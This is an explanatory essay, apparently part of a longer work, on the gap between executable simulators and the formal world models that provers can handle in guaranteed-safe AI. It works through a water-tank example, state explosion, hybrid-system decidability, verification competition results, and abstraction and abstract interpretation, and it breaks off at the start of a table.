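# The gap between a simulated world model and the model a prover can handle

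## The simulator that tests run and the model that a prover reads

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it on microprocessors, operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers, and some AI researchers now want to use it on AI systems. Such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world rather than to the world itself, so anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system will do no harm must first write a world model, which describes how the system's actions change its surroundings.

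World models rich enough to test against tend to be large programs, such as traffic simulators, physics engines or neural networks trained to predict what happens next. A prover (any tool that establishes a property for all behaviours of a model) usually cannot handle such a program, mainly because it has too many states, so its users give it a smaller model. The proof then applies to the smaller model and the tests to the larger one. Whether the two results support each other depends on how the models are related, which a safety claim obscures if it mentions only "the world model".

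### Guaranteed-safe AI

This question owes its present importance to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper groups several research programmes under one name and gives them a common three-part structure. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

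Without a world model, one can prove facts only about inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never sends a command above a certain voltage. A world model makes it possible to prove facts about outcomes, such as whether the command floods a basement, but the proof is only as reliable as the model's description of pumps and basements.

An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because designers cannot always assign probabilities, for example to what a person will do. In that case the model can list the possible behaviours, and the verifier can check the specification against each one. The specification ψ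 assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range that someone has declared permissible. Under the definition, *m* should also cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes.

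Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each kind would provide if built successfully. Level 0 has no world model, and the training data contains unexamined assumptions about the world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people can test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts must audit the causal models in full. At level 4, the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning roughly that it simplifies them without leaving out anything that can happen. Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

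This ranking concerns trust, and a highly trusted model may still be practically impossible to prove anything about. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a world model with a more abstract state space may be easier to verify but somewhat less accurate in its predictions.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
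| 1 | Ad-hoc tests of the AI system |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool invents new inputs in response to the system's earlier outputs |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
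| 7 | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing, which can look first where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure; a formal proof of safety is the case where the bound is 0 |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. In this literature, "verifier" is a broad term that includes plain testing at the lower levels. The narrower term "prover" fits levels 9 and 10, where a result holds for everything the model allows.

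*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme thesis from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), placed the verification work that the agency wanted to fund at levels 7 to 9 of the scale. That range included estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that adversarial training accompanied them. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the agency has since redirected £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. The programme still starts with a formal model of the system, followed by specifications and then certificates.

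### A tank, its runs and its bad states

A water tank is enough to show what a proof about a world model consists of. At each time step the tank loses half its water, and a pump adds 1.2 metres. If the level now is *x*, the next level is

x′ = 0.5x + 1.2.

The starting level is at least 0 metres and less than 1 metre, and the tank overflows at 2.5 metres. In the framework's terms, the pump's controller stands in for the AI system, and its policy is to always add the same amount. The formula is the world model, and the specification is that the tank never overflows.

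A state is a complete description of the modelled situation at one moment. The tank's state is a single number, its level. A transition is a step from one state to another that the model permits, so 0.2 → 1.3 is a transition of the tank and 0.2 → 2 is not. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and in which each later state follows from the previous one by a transition. The tank's bad states are all levels of 2.5 metres or more, and the safety property holds if no run reaches a bad state.

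The computer scientists Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi similarly describe safety properties as claims that a system always stays within an allowed region, and they note that any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. If the tank overflows, it does so at a particular step, and an observer who has watched the run up to that step knows the property has been violated. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to mean the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour, whatever their logical form.

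A start at exactly 1 metre lies just outside the permitted range, and every permitted run stays below the run from there. Its levels are

1, 1.7, 2.05, 2.225, 2.3125, 2.35625, …

The rises get smaller as the water approaches 2.4 metres, the level at which the pump replaces exactly what the tank loses (the solution of x = 0.5x + 1.2). The distance to that level halves at every step, from 1.4 to 0.7 to 0.35 and so on, so after *n* steps the water is at 2.4 − 1.4 × 0.5ⁿ metres. It never reaches 2.4 metres, which is 10 centimetres below the rim.

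### One run or all of them

Suppose a tester starts the tank at 0.2 metres and runs it for four steps. The levels are 1.3, 1.85, 2.125 and 2.2625 metres, with no overflow. This shows only that the tank doesn't overflow in the first four steps from that starting level. There are infinitely many other starting levels, and every run goes on forever.

A proof handles them together. If the level is below 2.4, half of it is below 1.2, and adding 1.2 gives a next level that is also below 2.4. Every run starts below 1 metre, so repeating this step shows that no run ever reaches 2.4, and therefore none reaches 2.5. The argument covers every starting level and every number of steps. On the scale above, it is a level 10 verification, though of a very small world.

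For the tank, a tester can start at 1 metre, the worst case, and watch the level flatten out. This test is conclusive only if the tester knows that higher starts always give higher levels later, and that the flattening continues after the test stops. Both are facts about all runs, which no single run can show, so the test relies on part of a proof that someone has already done.

Model checkers, one family of provers, automate this kind of reasoning for more complicated systems. *Transition Systems and Linear-Time Properties* (Katoen, 2012) presents their input as a transition system (a set of states and the transitions between them) and a property written in a formal language. If the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which is a behaviour of the model that violates it.

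Testing, unlike proof, needs only something that runs, and nobody has to understand how it works inside. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that treat the system under test as a closed box and test it in simulation. Some look for disturbances that make the system fail, some look for the most likely failure, and others estimate the probability of failure. The survey's reason for using these methods is that formal verification of a complex autonomous system may be impossible and real-world tests may be dangerous. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both sampling-based failure search and formal reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach.

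The word "verified" does not always make clear whether a model was tested or proved correct. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines world models that a language model writes as program code for a planner to use in games. The usual procedure accepts such a program once it predicts every transition correctly on a set of randomly sampled games. Even a perfect score on this test is not a proof. Random play rarely gets far into a game, whereas a competent planner concentrates on the deep and unusual positions where games are decided, so a program could pass the test and still be wrong in those positions. This argument shows that such a program could exist, but not how often one does.

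### Two objects under one name

The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI uses a single symbol, *m*, for the world model. In practice, "world model" often refers to two objects. One is the simulator, executable code that takes a state and an action and produces the next state, one run at a time. The other is the formal model, a description with a fixed mathematical meaning from which a prover can derive facts about all runs at once.

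Simulation practitioners have long distinguished a model's specification from the program that implements it. Balci (1998) treats the accuracy of the conversion from one to the other as a separate check, which he calls "model verification", or building the model right. Checking whether the model matches the real system is "model validation", or building the right model. So a simulation can fail even when its specification is good, because the program may not implement it accurately.

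Even for the error-free tank, the code and the formula have slightly different runs. In the formula, the level keeps rising towards 2.4 metres forever. In a program that stores levels in the standard 64-bit number format, it stops rising after about fifty steps, when the remaining distance becomes too small for the format to express. The difference doesn't matter here because there are 10 centimetres to spare.

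Some researchers hope to use one program as both the simulator that tests run and the model that a prover reads. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes OpenWorld, a system in which a world is a program with a symbolic state, a discrete set of actions and a transition function that people can read as well as run. The paper contrasts this with learned simulators, whose errors affect the score of any policy tested in them. An OpenWorld world "runs exactly", so the score contains no such error. This helps when the program defines the world, as the rules of a game do. But if the program represents something else, such as a factory, exact execution guarantees only that the computer follows the program, including any mistakes in how it describes the factory.

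Other proposals use two separate models from the start. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model from experience and also build a symbolic abstraction for verification. Because the prover would work only on the abstraction, the plan depends on knowing how much the abstraction differs from the predictive model. The paper cites earlier work on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error.

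There is also a gap between any model and the world, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can certify that it is closed. A proof may cover every execution that a formal specification of the world admits, but the specification is still a model, and adding detail extends what it covers without making it complete. The argument seems right, and it applies to simulators as much as to formal models. The gap between a simulator and a formal model is a different problem, because people wrote or trained both and can inspect both, at least in principle. A proof can also cover how the two relate. Ammann raises the practical question of how someone who receives a certificate can know that the proof pertains to the system in question "and not some other system".

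### The pump error

For the tank, "some other system" takes one extra term. Suppose the team that tests the controller has measured the pump and found that it does not deliver exactly 1.2 metres each time. Their simulator therefore computes

x′ = 0.5x + 1.2 + e,

where *e* is a fresh error at every step, somewhere between −*d* and *d* metres. The prover still has the formula without *e*. Both teams would say, quite naturally, that they work with "the tank model". Yet if the error happens to be 1 centimetre, the simulator goes from 0.2 to 1.31 metres, and the formal model contains no such transition. The proof that no run reaches 2.4 metres was about a system that cannot make this step.

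Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to discount a proof for the faults of its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a fault rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 37 per cent. The formula doesn't help with the tank, because the pump is slightly off at practically every step. This puts ε close to 1 and the guaranteed probability close to 0, even if the error is never larger than a millimetre. The formula accounts only for how often the model is wrong, but the tank's safety depends on how far wrong it is. The highest level that the proof allows for is 10 centimetres below the rim. Whether that margin is enough depends on *d* and on how much of each error remains when the next one occurs.

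## Why a prover cannot take the simulator as it is

The proof about the tank took a few lines because the tank's world model is one line of arithmetic. A traffic simulator might have ten cars, a physics engine that computes how they brake and collide, and a renderer that draws what their cameras see. This program has too many states for a prover, some of its quantities vary continuously, nobody has written down what its code means mathematically, and its arithmetic differs from the arithmetic used in proofs. Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place.

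### Size

Veith's *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction* defines the states of a program with *n* variables as all the lists of *n* values, one for each variable. If every variable has *k* possible values, there are kⁿ states. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years, and storing them at nine bytes each would take about a billion terabytes.

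Components that run in parallel multiply these numbers. If each car is described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading, and each of these four numbers is rounded to one of 100 values, one car has 10⁸ states and ten cars have 10⁸⁰. An eleventh car makes a simulation take roughly a tenth longer, but it multiplies the number of states by a hundred million. This growth is called state explosion. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) calls it the main technical challenge in model checking.

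A prover needs to check only the states that some run can reach. Traffic lights with a fixed cycle have few such states, but simulated drivers who can steer and brake freely can reach most combinations of positions and speeds.

### Reductions that keep every behaviour

An explicit-state model checker visits states one at a time and stores each one to avoid visiting it again. Several techniques reduce this work without changing the answer.

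A symbolic model checker stores whole sets of states as formulas. It can represent these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one bit at a time and merge branches that continue identically. If a state has 500 bits, the set of states with an even number of ones has 2⁴⁹⁹ members, but a diagram with about 1,000 nodes can represent it. Clarke and colleagues recount that Ken McMillan realized in 1987 that model checkers could use these diagrams, and that he verified examples with more than 10²⁰ states. Later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰ states.

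That is far more than the 10⁸⁰ states of the ten cars, but the diagrams stay small only if the set has a regular structure. Multiplication, which a physics engine does at almost every step, destroys this regularity. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the questions.

Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only by a swap of identical components. If the ten cars are interchangeable, the prover can check one arrangement instead of up to 10! (3,628,800). That still leaves more than 10⁷³ states, and the saving shrinks if the cars differ in length or destination.

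Partial-order reduction applies when independent steps can happen in any order. If ten processes each take one such step, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. Following one order visits only 11 of them. The technique suits communication protocols, whose processes proceed separately. A traffic simulator usually moves all its cars at every tick, so there are few alternative orders to skip. Cars that react to one another also do not take independent steps.

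Clarke and colleagues regard abstraction as more general and flexible than either of these reductions. One of their test cases was a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which allow up to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, states. Two symbolic model checkers failed on it. The tool built by Clarke and colleagues abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, and could then handle the design and find a subtle error in it. But abstraction discards information, so a careless abstraction can give a wrong answer about the original design.

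### Continuous quantities

The figure of 10⁸⁰ depended on rounding. Without rounding, no list can contain even the tank's starting levels, but a prover can still reason about them as a set. After one step, the levels from 0 to just below 1 become the levels from 1.2 to just below 1.7. The next sets run from 1.8 to 2.05 and from 2.1 to 2.225. Each of these intervals covers infinitely many runs. (A prover can also work on a grid of cells, provided that someone bounds the error this introduces.)

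Systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching are harder. Suppose the pump switches off when the water rises above 2 metres and on again when it falls below 1 metre. The tank now has two modes, and the level follows a different equation in each. A hybrid automaton describes such a system by its modes, the equations of motion in each mode and the conditions for switching.

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1995) examines whether an algorithm can determine if a hybrid automaton ever reaches a given set of states. This problem is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every automaton. Continuous variables can store the counters of a simple computer while the modes act as its program, so an algorithm for reachability would also determine whether any given program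 halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The paper also identifies a decidable class, in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits, independently of the other variables, and has to be reset whenever those limits change. Slightly more general classes are undecidable.

This result means that every tool has some inputs on which it runs forever, stops without an answer or computes something coarser than the exact set of reachable states, though proofs about particular automata are still possible. Some researchers narrow the problem in response. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) introduces a logic for robust hybrid systems, and "robust" in this field usually means that a small enough disturbance does not change the answer. This restriction seems mild for safety work, since few engineers would trust a system that is safe only if every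 quantity has exactly its nominal value.

### Code without a stated meaning

A prover has to know what each operation in a model does for all inputs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats AI components as black boxes, known only through their inputs and outputs. Its method trains a neural network on samples of a system's behaviour until the network can serve as a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system meets its requirement. Samples are enough for the training, but the final check that the certificate holds everywhere uses a solver, which needs full knowledge of the model.

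Anyone with a physics engine's source code can inspect how it works, but developers write this large program to run fast and produce plausible motion, usually without first stating a mathematical definition for it to implement. When two cars touch, for example, an engine may adjust the contact forces a fixed number of times and then move on, even if the forces do not yet satisfy the equations of mechanics. The only complete description of such a step is the code itself, including its special cases and its calls to graphics hardware. A renderer adds calculations for every pixel of every image.

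Some provers accept source code. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on an annual competition among tools that check C and Java programs. In principle, such a tool could analyze a physics engine's code directly, but the state explosion would be severe because every array entry and loop counter would be part of the state.

People who verify neural controllers therefore usually start from equations. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the system that such a network controls typically appears as differential equations or a hybrid automaton. Somebody has to write these down, and even translating between established notations takes work. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, includes a category for theorem provers. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for that category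 (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of only five examples from Simulink, a common engineering package. Users must translate these before a prover can read them. One tool, HHLPy, could not take 8 of 61 simple examples written for another prover, because the two formal languages differ in meaning.

### Computer arithmetic

Proofs often treat quantities as real numbers and motion as the exact solution of a differential equation. A simulator instead advances in finite time steps and rounds its numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the program adds first.

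Time steps can cause much larger differences. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with units chosen so that its position *x* and velocity *v* obey x′ = v and v′ = −x, where the prime now means the rate of change. In the exact solution, the weight swings equally far forever. The simplest stepping rule, forward Euler, holds the current rates constant for the whole step Δt, which multiplies x² + v² by 1 + Δt² each time. With steps of 0.1 seconds the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the swing is about 64 per cent wider. The code therefore violates the requirement that the weight never swing 1.5 times as far as at the start, although the equation satisfies it. The related backward Euler rule makes the swing shrink, so code that uses it could pass a test for a requirement that the equation violates.

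A controller's timing matters in the same way. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a pendulum controlled by a network that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. Three tools proved that the pendulum's angle stays within the required range. A fourth, immrax, can only handle a network that updates its command continuously, and in that model it found a run that violates the requirement. Both results can be correct because they concern different models.

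Some provers control numerical error carefully. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear dynamics (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how DynIbex accounts for both rounding and the error of finite time steps, and how Ariadne controls rounding in every operation. These precautions cover the prover's own calculations, so the result holds for the exact equations, but they don't cover errors in somebody else's simulator. Not all tools go this far. For a pair of coupled oscillators, PRoTECT produced a certificate that is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

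### What each kind of prover accepts

| Method | Input | Where it stops scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit-state model checking | A finite transition system, or a program that generates one | Too many individual states to visit and store |
| Symbolic model checking | A finite system whose transitions are formulas, usually over bits | Formulas or diagrams that grow too large |
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, a set of starting states and usually a time limit | Strong nonlinearity, wide starting sets and frequent control steps |
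| Constraint solving | Logical and arithmetical formulas for the steps of a run | Long runs and nonlinear arithmetic |
| Theorem proving | A model and a claim in a formal logic, often with hints from a person | Proof ideas that neither the person nor the tool finds |

Constraint solving turns a safety question into a search for numbers. To check whether the tank can overflow at step four, a solver could look for a starting level between 0 and 1 and four later levels, each calculated from the previous one by x′ = 0.5x + 1.2, with the last at least 2.5. No such numbers exist, so no run overflows at step four. Each further step adds variables and constraints. To cover all steps at once, the solver can look for a level below 2.4 whose next level is 2.4 or higher. No such level exists, which is the core of the earlier proof.

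The arithmetic here is linear and easy. For polynomials over the real numbers, the standard general method can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If formulas can also contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide all of them. One *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) groups bounded model checking, which searches over a fixed number of steps, with systems whose variables change at constant rates within each mode. The competition in this category covered four tools and eleven problems.

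Reachability analysis computes how sets of states change over time, as with the tank's intervals. When the equations are nonlinear, the exact set soon has a complicated shape, so the tool encloses it in a simpler one. The enclosure contains some extra states, the next step carries them forward, and the excess can grow until the result is useless. The coupled oscillators in the report by Geretti and colleagues have only five variables, but Ariadne could not finish in a reasonable time, and CORA had to divide the starting set into 13 parts. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds, so performance depends heavily on how well a method suits the problem.

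Linear equations avoid most of this trouble. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that CORA analysed heat flow through a block at 125,000 points in about 20 minutes. No tool solved the version with a million points, where storing every entry of the matrix would take eight terabytes.

A theorem prover does not need enclosures if it has an invariant, a property that every step preserves. Geretti and colleagues used several tools to bound the total concentration of three substances in a model of a chemical reaction. Four reachability tools took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. The theorem prover KeYmaera X showed in 0.2 seconds that the total never changes at any reaction rates.

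Finding the invariant is often the hard part. Mitsch and colleagues report eight larger case studies, including trains, aircraft and robots. KeYmaera X proved all eight when people supplied proof scripts, and five automatically. Of 141 smaller nonlinear problems, it proved 101 with scripts and 85 automatically. HHLPy proved 103 of the 141, and its developers had found no suitable invariant for most of the rest.

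### The present scale for neural controllers

The competition for neural controllers is the closest of these to the AI case, because its tools must analyse a trained network together with the system it controls. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 problems. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The problems and hardware were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved nearly the same problems, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

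| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, two cars | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
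| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts to obtain the quadrotor proof, which covers five seconds of flight. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume. For the docking problem, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the computed enclosures grow too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

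They also note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop. In a closed loop, the network's output changes the state, which becomes the network's next input, and the excess from each enclosure can build up. A ten-second run of the competition's cart-and-pole problem, with a control step every 0.02 seconds, repeats this loop 500 times. Training the controller on sets of states instead of single points can help. In the navigation problem, CORA needed 2 seconds for a controller trained this way and 412 seconds for a conventionally trained one.

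Even these small models sometimes had to be changed before the tools could handle them. In a traffic problem from the report by Geretti and colleagues, disturbances to the car may vary arbitrarily over time. JuliaReach cannot represent that, so its users assumed disturbances that are unknown but constant. Its proof therefore does not cover a car that is pushed first one way and then the other.

An aircraft problem in the report by Sasaki and colleagues shows how much such a change can matter. A network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose any of several accelerations in response. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers also allowed versions with one fixed rule for choosing. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved safety if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration and found a violation if the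 pilot always takes the worst. The proof for the middle acceleration is correct, but it does not establish the original requirement, which covers every acceleration the pilot may choose.

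## When a proof about a smaller model holds for a larger one

The simplified aircraft model leaves out some of the pilot's choices. A simplification that only adds possibilities avoids this defect, because the more permissive model contains all of the original's runs. If no run of the permissive model reaches a bad state, then no run of the original does either.

Urban's lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation* (2025) illustrate the idea with a shopping basket. Its four items cost 9.95, 35.85, 24.95 and 4.85 dollars, or 75.60 in total. Rounding each price up to the next ten gives 90, so a shopper with 100 dollars can add the rounded prices in her head and be sure that she can pay. With 80 dollars she could also pay, but the rounded sum is more than 80, so she gets a false alarm. If she rounds each price to the nearest ten instead, the sum is 70, and with 72 dollars she would wrongly conclude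 that she can pay.

### Grouping states

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, apply the same idea to programs and circuits. A function *h* assigns every state of the concrete model (the more detailed one) to a group, and each group becomes a single state of the abstraction. A group is a starting state if at least one of its members is. The rule for transitions is similar:

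A → B if there is a state *s* in A and a state *t* in B with *s* → *t*.

One such pair is enough, even if no other member of A can step into B. This construction is called existential abstraction because logicians call a "there is" claim existential.

The tank, without the pump error, can be at infinitely many levels. Three groups, called cells, cover all the levels that matter here. Below, a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round bracket excludes it.

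| Cell | Levels one step later | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low, [0, 1) | From 1.2 to just below 1.7 | To the middle cell |
| Middle, [1, 2) | From 1.7 to just below 2.2 | To the middle cell and the high cell |
| High, [2, 3) | From 2.2 to just below 2.7 | To the high cell |

The abstraction has three states and four transitions, and the low cell is its only starting state. It also has runs that the tank does not, including one that goes from the low cell to the middle cell and stays there forever, whereas the real level is above 2 metres after at most three steps. This happens because the abstraction records only the cell, not the exact level. Water at 1.2 metres rises to 1.8, which is still in the middle cell, but at the next step the abstraction again allows any level between 1 and 2.

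### Why safety carries over

The general condition for transferring a safety proof is a simulation relation. The definition by Grumberg, in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, pairs states of the concrete model with states of the abstraction. For safety, the pairing has to meet three conditions:

1. Every starting state of the concrete model has a partner among the starting states of the abstraction.
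2. If *s* has the partner *a*, and the concrete model has a transition *s* → *t*, then the abstraction has a transition from *a* to some partner of *t*.
3. If *s* is bad, every partner of *s* is bad.

Grumberg's version of the third condition is stricter because it requires partners to agree on all the basic properties that a claim may mention. When a simulation relation exists, researchers say the abstraction "simulates" the concrete model. The term is awkward here because the concrete model may itself be a simulator.

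Veith presents the second condition as a game. One player, Spoiler, makes a step in the concrete model, and the other, Duplicator, has to answer with a matching step in the abstraction. Duplicator loses if there is no matching step and wins if the game goes on forever.

The proof that safety carries over uses induction on the length of a run. It shows that for any concrete run *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the abstraction has a run *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in which each *a*ᵢ is a partner of *s*ᵢ. For *n* = 0, this is condition 1. Suppose it holds for all runs of *n* steps, and consider a run with one more step, *s*ₙ → *s*ₙ₊₁. By condition 2, the abstraction has a transition from *a*ₙ to some partner of *s*ₙ₊₁, which extends the abstract run and completes the induction.

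If a concrete run reaches a bad state, then by condition 3 the matching abstract run does too. So if a prover has shown that no abstract run reaches a bad state, no concrete run does either.

Existential abstraction always satisfies the first two conditions if each state is paired with the group that contains it. Any concrete transition *s* → *t* is enough to create a transition from the group containing *s* to the group containing *t*. To satisfy the third condition, the prover's users have to count a group as bad if any member is bad.

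The argument doesn't depend on how many states the concrete model has, so it applies to the tank's infinitely many levels. It also doesn't require every abstract transition to have a concrete counterpart. Extra abstract transitions can't make a safety proof wrong, but they can make one impossible to find.

In the tank example, the high cell includes the overflow levels from 2.5 metres upwards, so the whole cell counts as bad. A model checker would report the run from low to middle to high as a counterexample. The real tank never reaches 2.4 metres, so the property is true, but the proof fails even though the abstraction is sound. Refinement, which makes an abstraction more precise, can remove such a false alarm. If the rim were at 3 metres, the same three cells would be enough for a proof, since no transition leads out of them.

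### Building the abstraction from the program

Building an existential abstraction directly from its definition requires going through the concrete model's transitions, and there are usually too many. Clarke, Grumberg and Long avoid this by working from the program's text, replacing each elementary operation with an abstract version and combining the results. They prove that the combined model contains every transition of the existential abstraction, but it may also contain others.

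In the tank, the elementary operations are halving the level and adding 1.2. Suppose the prover records the result of each operation only as a cell of width 1. Halving a level in the low cell gives a level below 0.5, which the prover records as "between 0 and 1". Adding 1.2 to that gives anything from 1.2 to just below 2.2. The low cell now has a transition to the high cell, which the direct calculation excluded. Halving a level in the high cell gives a level between 1 and 1.5, which the prover records as "between 1 and 2", and adding 1.2 can then lead above 3 metres. This abstraction takes less computation and is still sound, but the prover can no longer use it to prove even that the water stays below 3 metres.

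With well-chosen groups, the method can handle operations that a direct approach cannot. Clarke and colleagues tested it on a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Binary decision diagrams grow exponentially for multiplication, so they replaced one factor and the output by their remainders after division by a number *m*. This grouping suits arithmetic because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of its parts. The model checker confirmed that the circuit always finishes and that, unless it reports an overflow, its output then has the right remainder.

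They repeated this for *m* = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the five remainders together determine any number below 110,880. A 16-bit output is at most 65,535, so the output itself has to be right. The verification took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

A circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed this check. To rule that out, the team used a second abstraction, which keeps only the length of each number in binary digits. If the two lengths add up to 16 or less, the product fits and the circuit must not report an overflow. If they add up to 18 or more, the circuit must report one. At 17 the product may or may not fit, so this check leaves those cases out. The choice of abstraction depends on the claim, since remainders can't be used to detect overflow, nor lengths to check the product. With other abstractions, the team verified an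 arithmetic unit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

In an exact abstraction, all members of a group can make the same moves between groups, and every claim has the same truth value in both models. Clarke and colleagues found that requiring exactness generally allows very little simplification.

### Abstraction and concretization maps

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a more general theory, abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. In this theory, an abstraction map α turns a set of concrete states into a description, and a concretization map γ turns a description into the set of all concrete states that fit it.

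Suppose the descriptions are intervals. For the set containing the levels 0.2, 1.3 and 1.85, α gives the interval from 0.2 to 1.85. Applying γ to this interval gives every level in it, including 1, which was not in the original set. Applying α and then γ can add states but never removes any.

Cousot and Cousot (2004), in *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation*, use pairs of maps with the property that, for every set *X* and description *Y*,

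α(X) ⊑ Y exactly when X ⊆ γ(Y).

The sign ⊑ means that the first description is at least as specific as the second, and ⊆ means that the first set is contained in the second. The property makes α(*X*) the most specific description that covers *X*. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. In the grouping method, *h* serves as α, and γ returns the members of a group.

An analysis that computes a description *D* is sound if everything the program can do lies in γ(*D*), in the notation of Cousot (2007). If γ(*D*) also contains no bad state, the program is safe.

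Intervals, unlike fixed cells, can have any endpoints, so an analysis that uses them may never stop. For the tank, the analysis starts with levels from 0 to 1 metre and extends the interval at every step, but the upper end keeps approaching 2.4 metres without reaching it. Cousot and Cousot use widening to make the calculation stop. One form of widening raises a growing bound to the next number on a short, fixed list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, the bound goes from 1 to 2 and then to 3 metres, where it stays because levels below 3 lead only to levels below 2.7.

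The bound of 3 metres is as coarse as the result from the three cells. But the analysis can now start from that bound and recompute it without widening, a form of what Cousot and Cousot call narrowing. The bound falls to 2.7, then 2.55, then 2.475 metres. This last value is below the rim, which proves that the tank is safe.

Abstractions can also be stacked, because composing two Galois connections gives another one. Cousot and Cousot start with a program's partial runs, keep only the first and last state of each, then only the set of states reachable from a start, and finally only an interval containing that set. Each stage discards information needed to answer some questions. For example, if the first and last states show that no run goes from *s* to *t*, then no run goes from *s* to *t* through *u*. If they show that a run does go from *s* to *t*, they don't show whether it passes through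 *u*.

### Claims that do not carry over

*Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), a set of lecture slides, classifies claims by whether they concern every run or some run, and whether a condition must hold always or eventually. All the examples below are true in the three-cell model if the high cell counts as an overflow.

| Type of claim | Example | True of the real tank? | Does a proof carry over in general? |
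|---|---|---|---|
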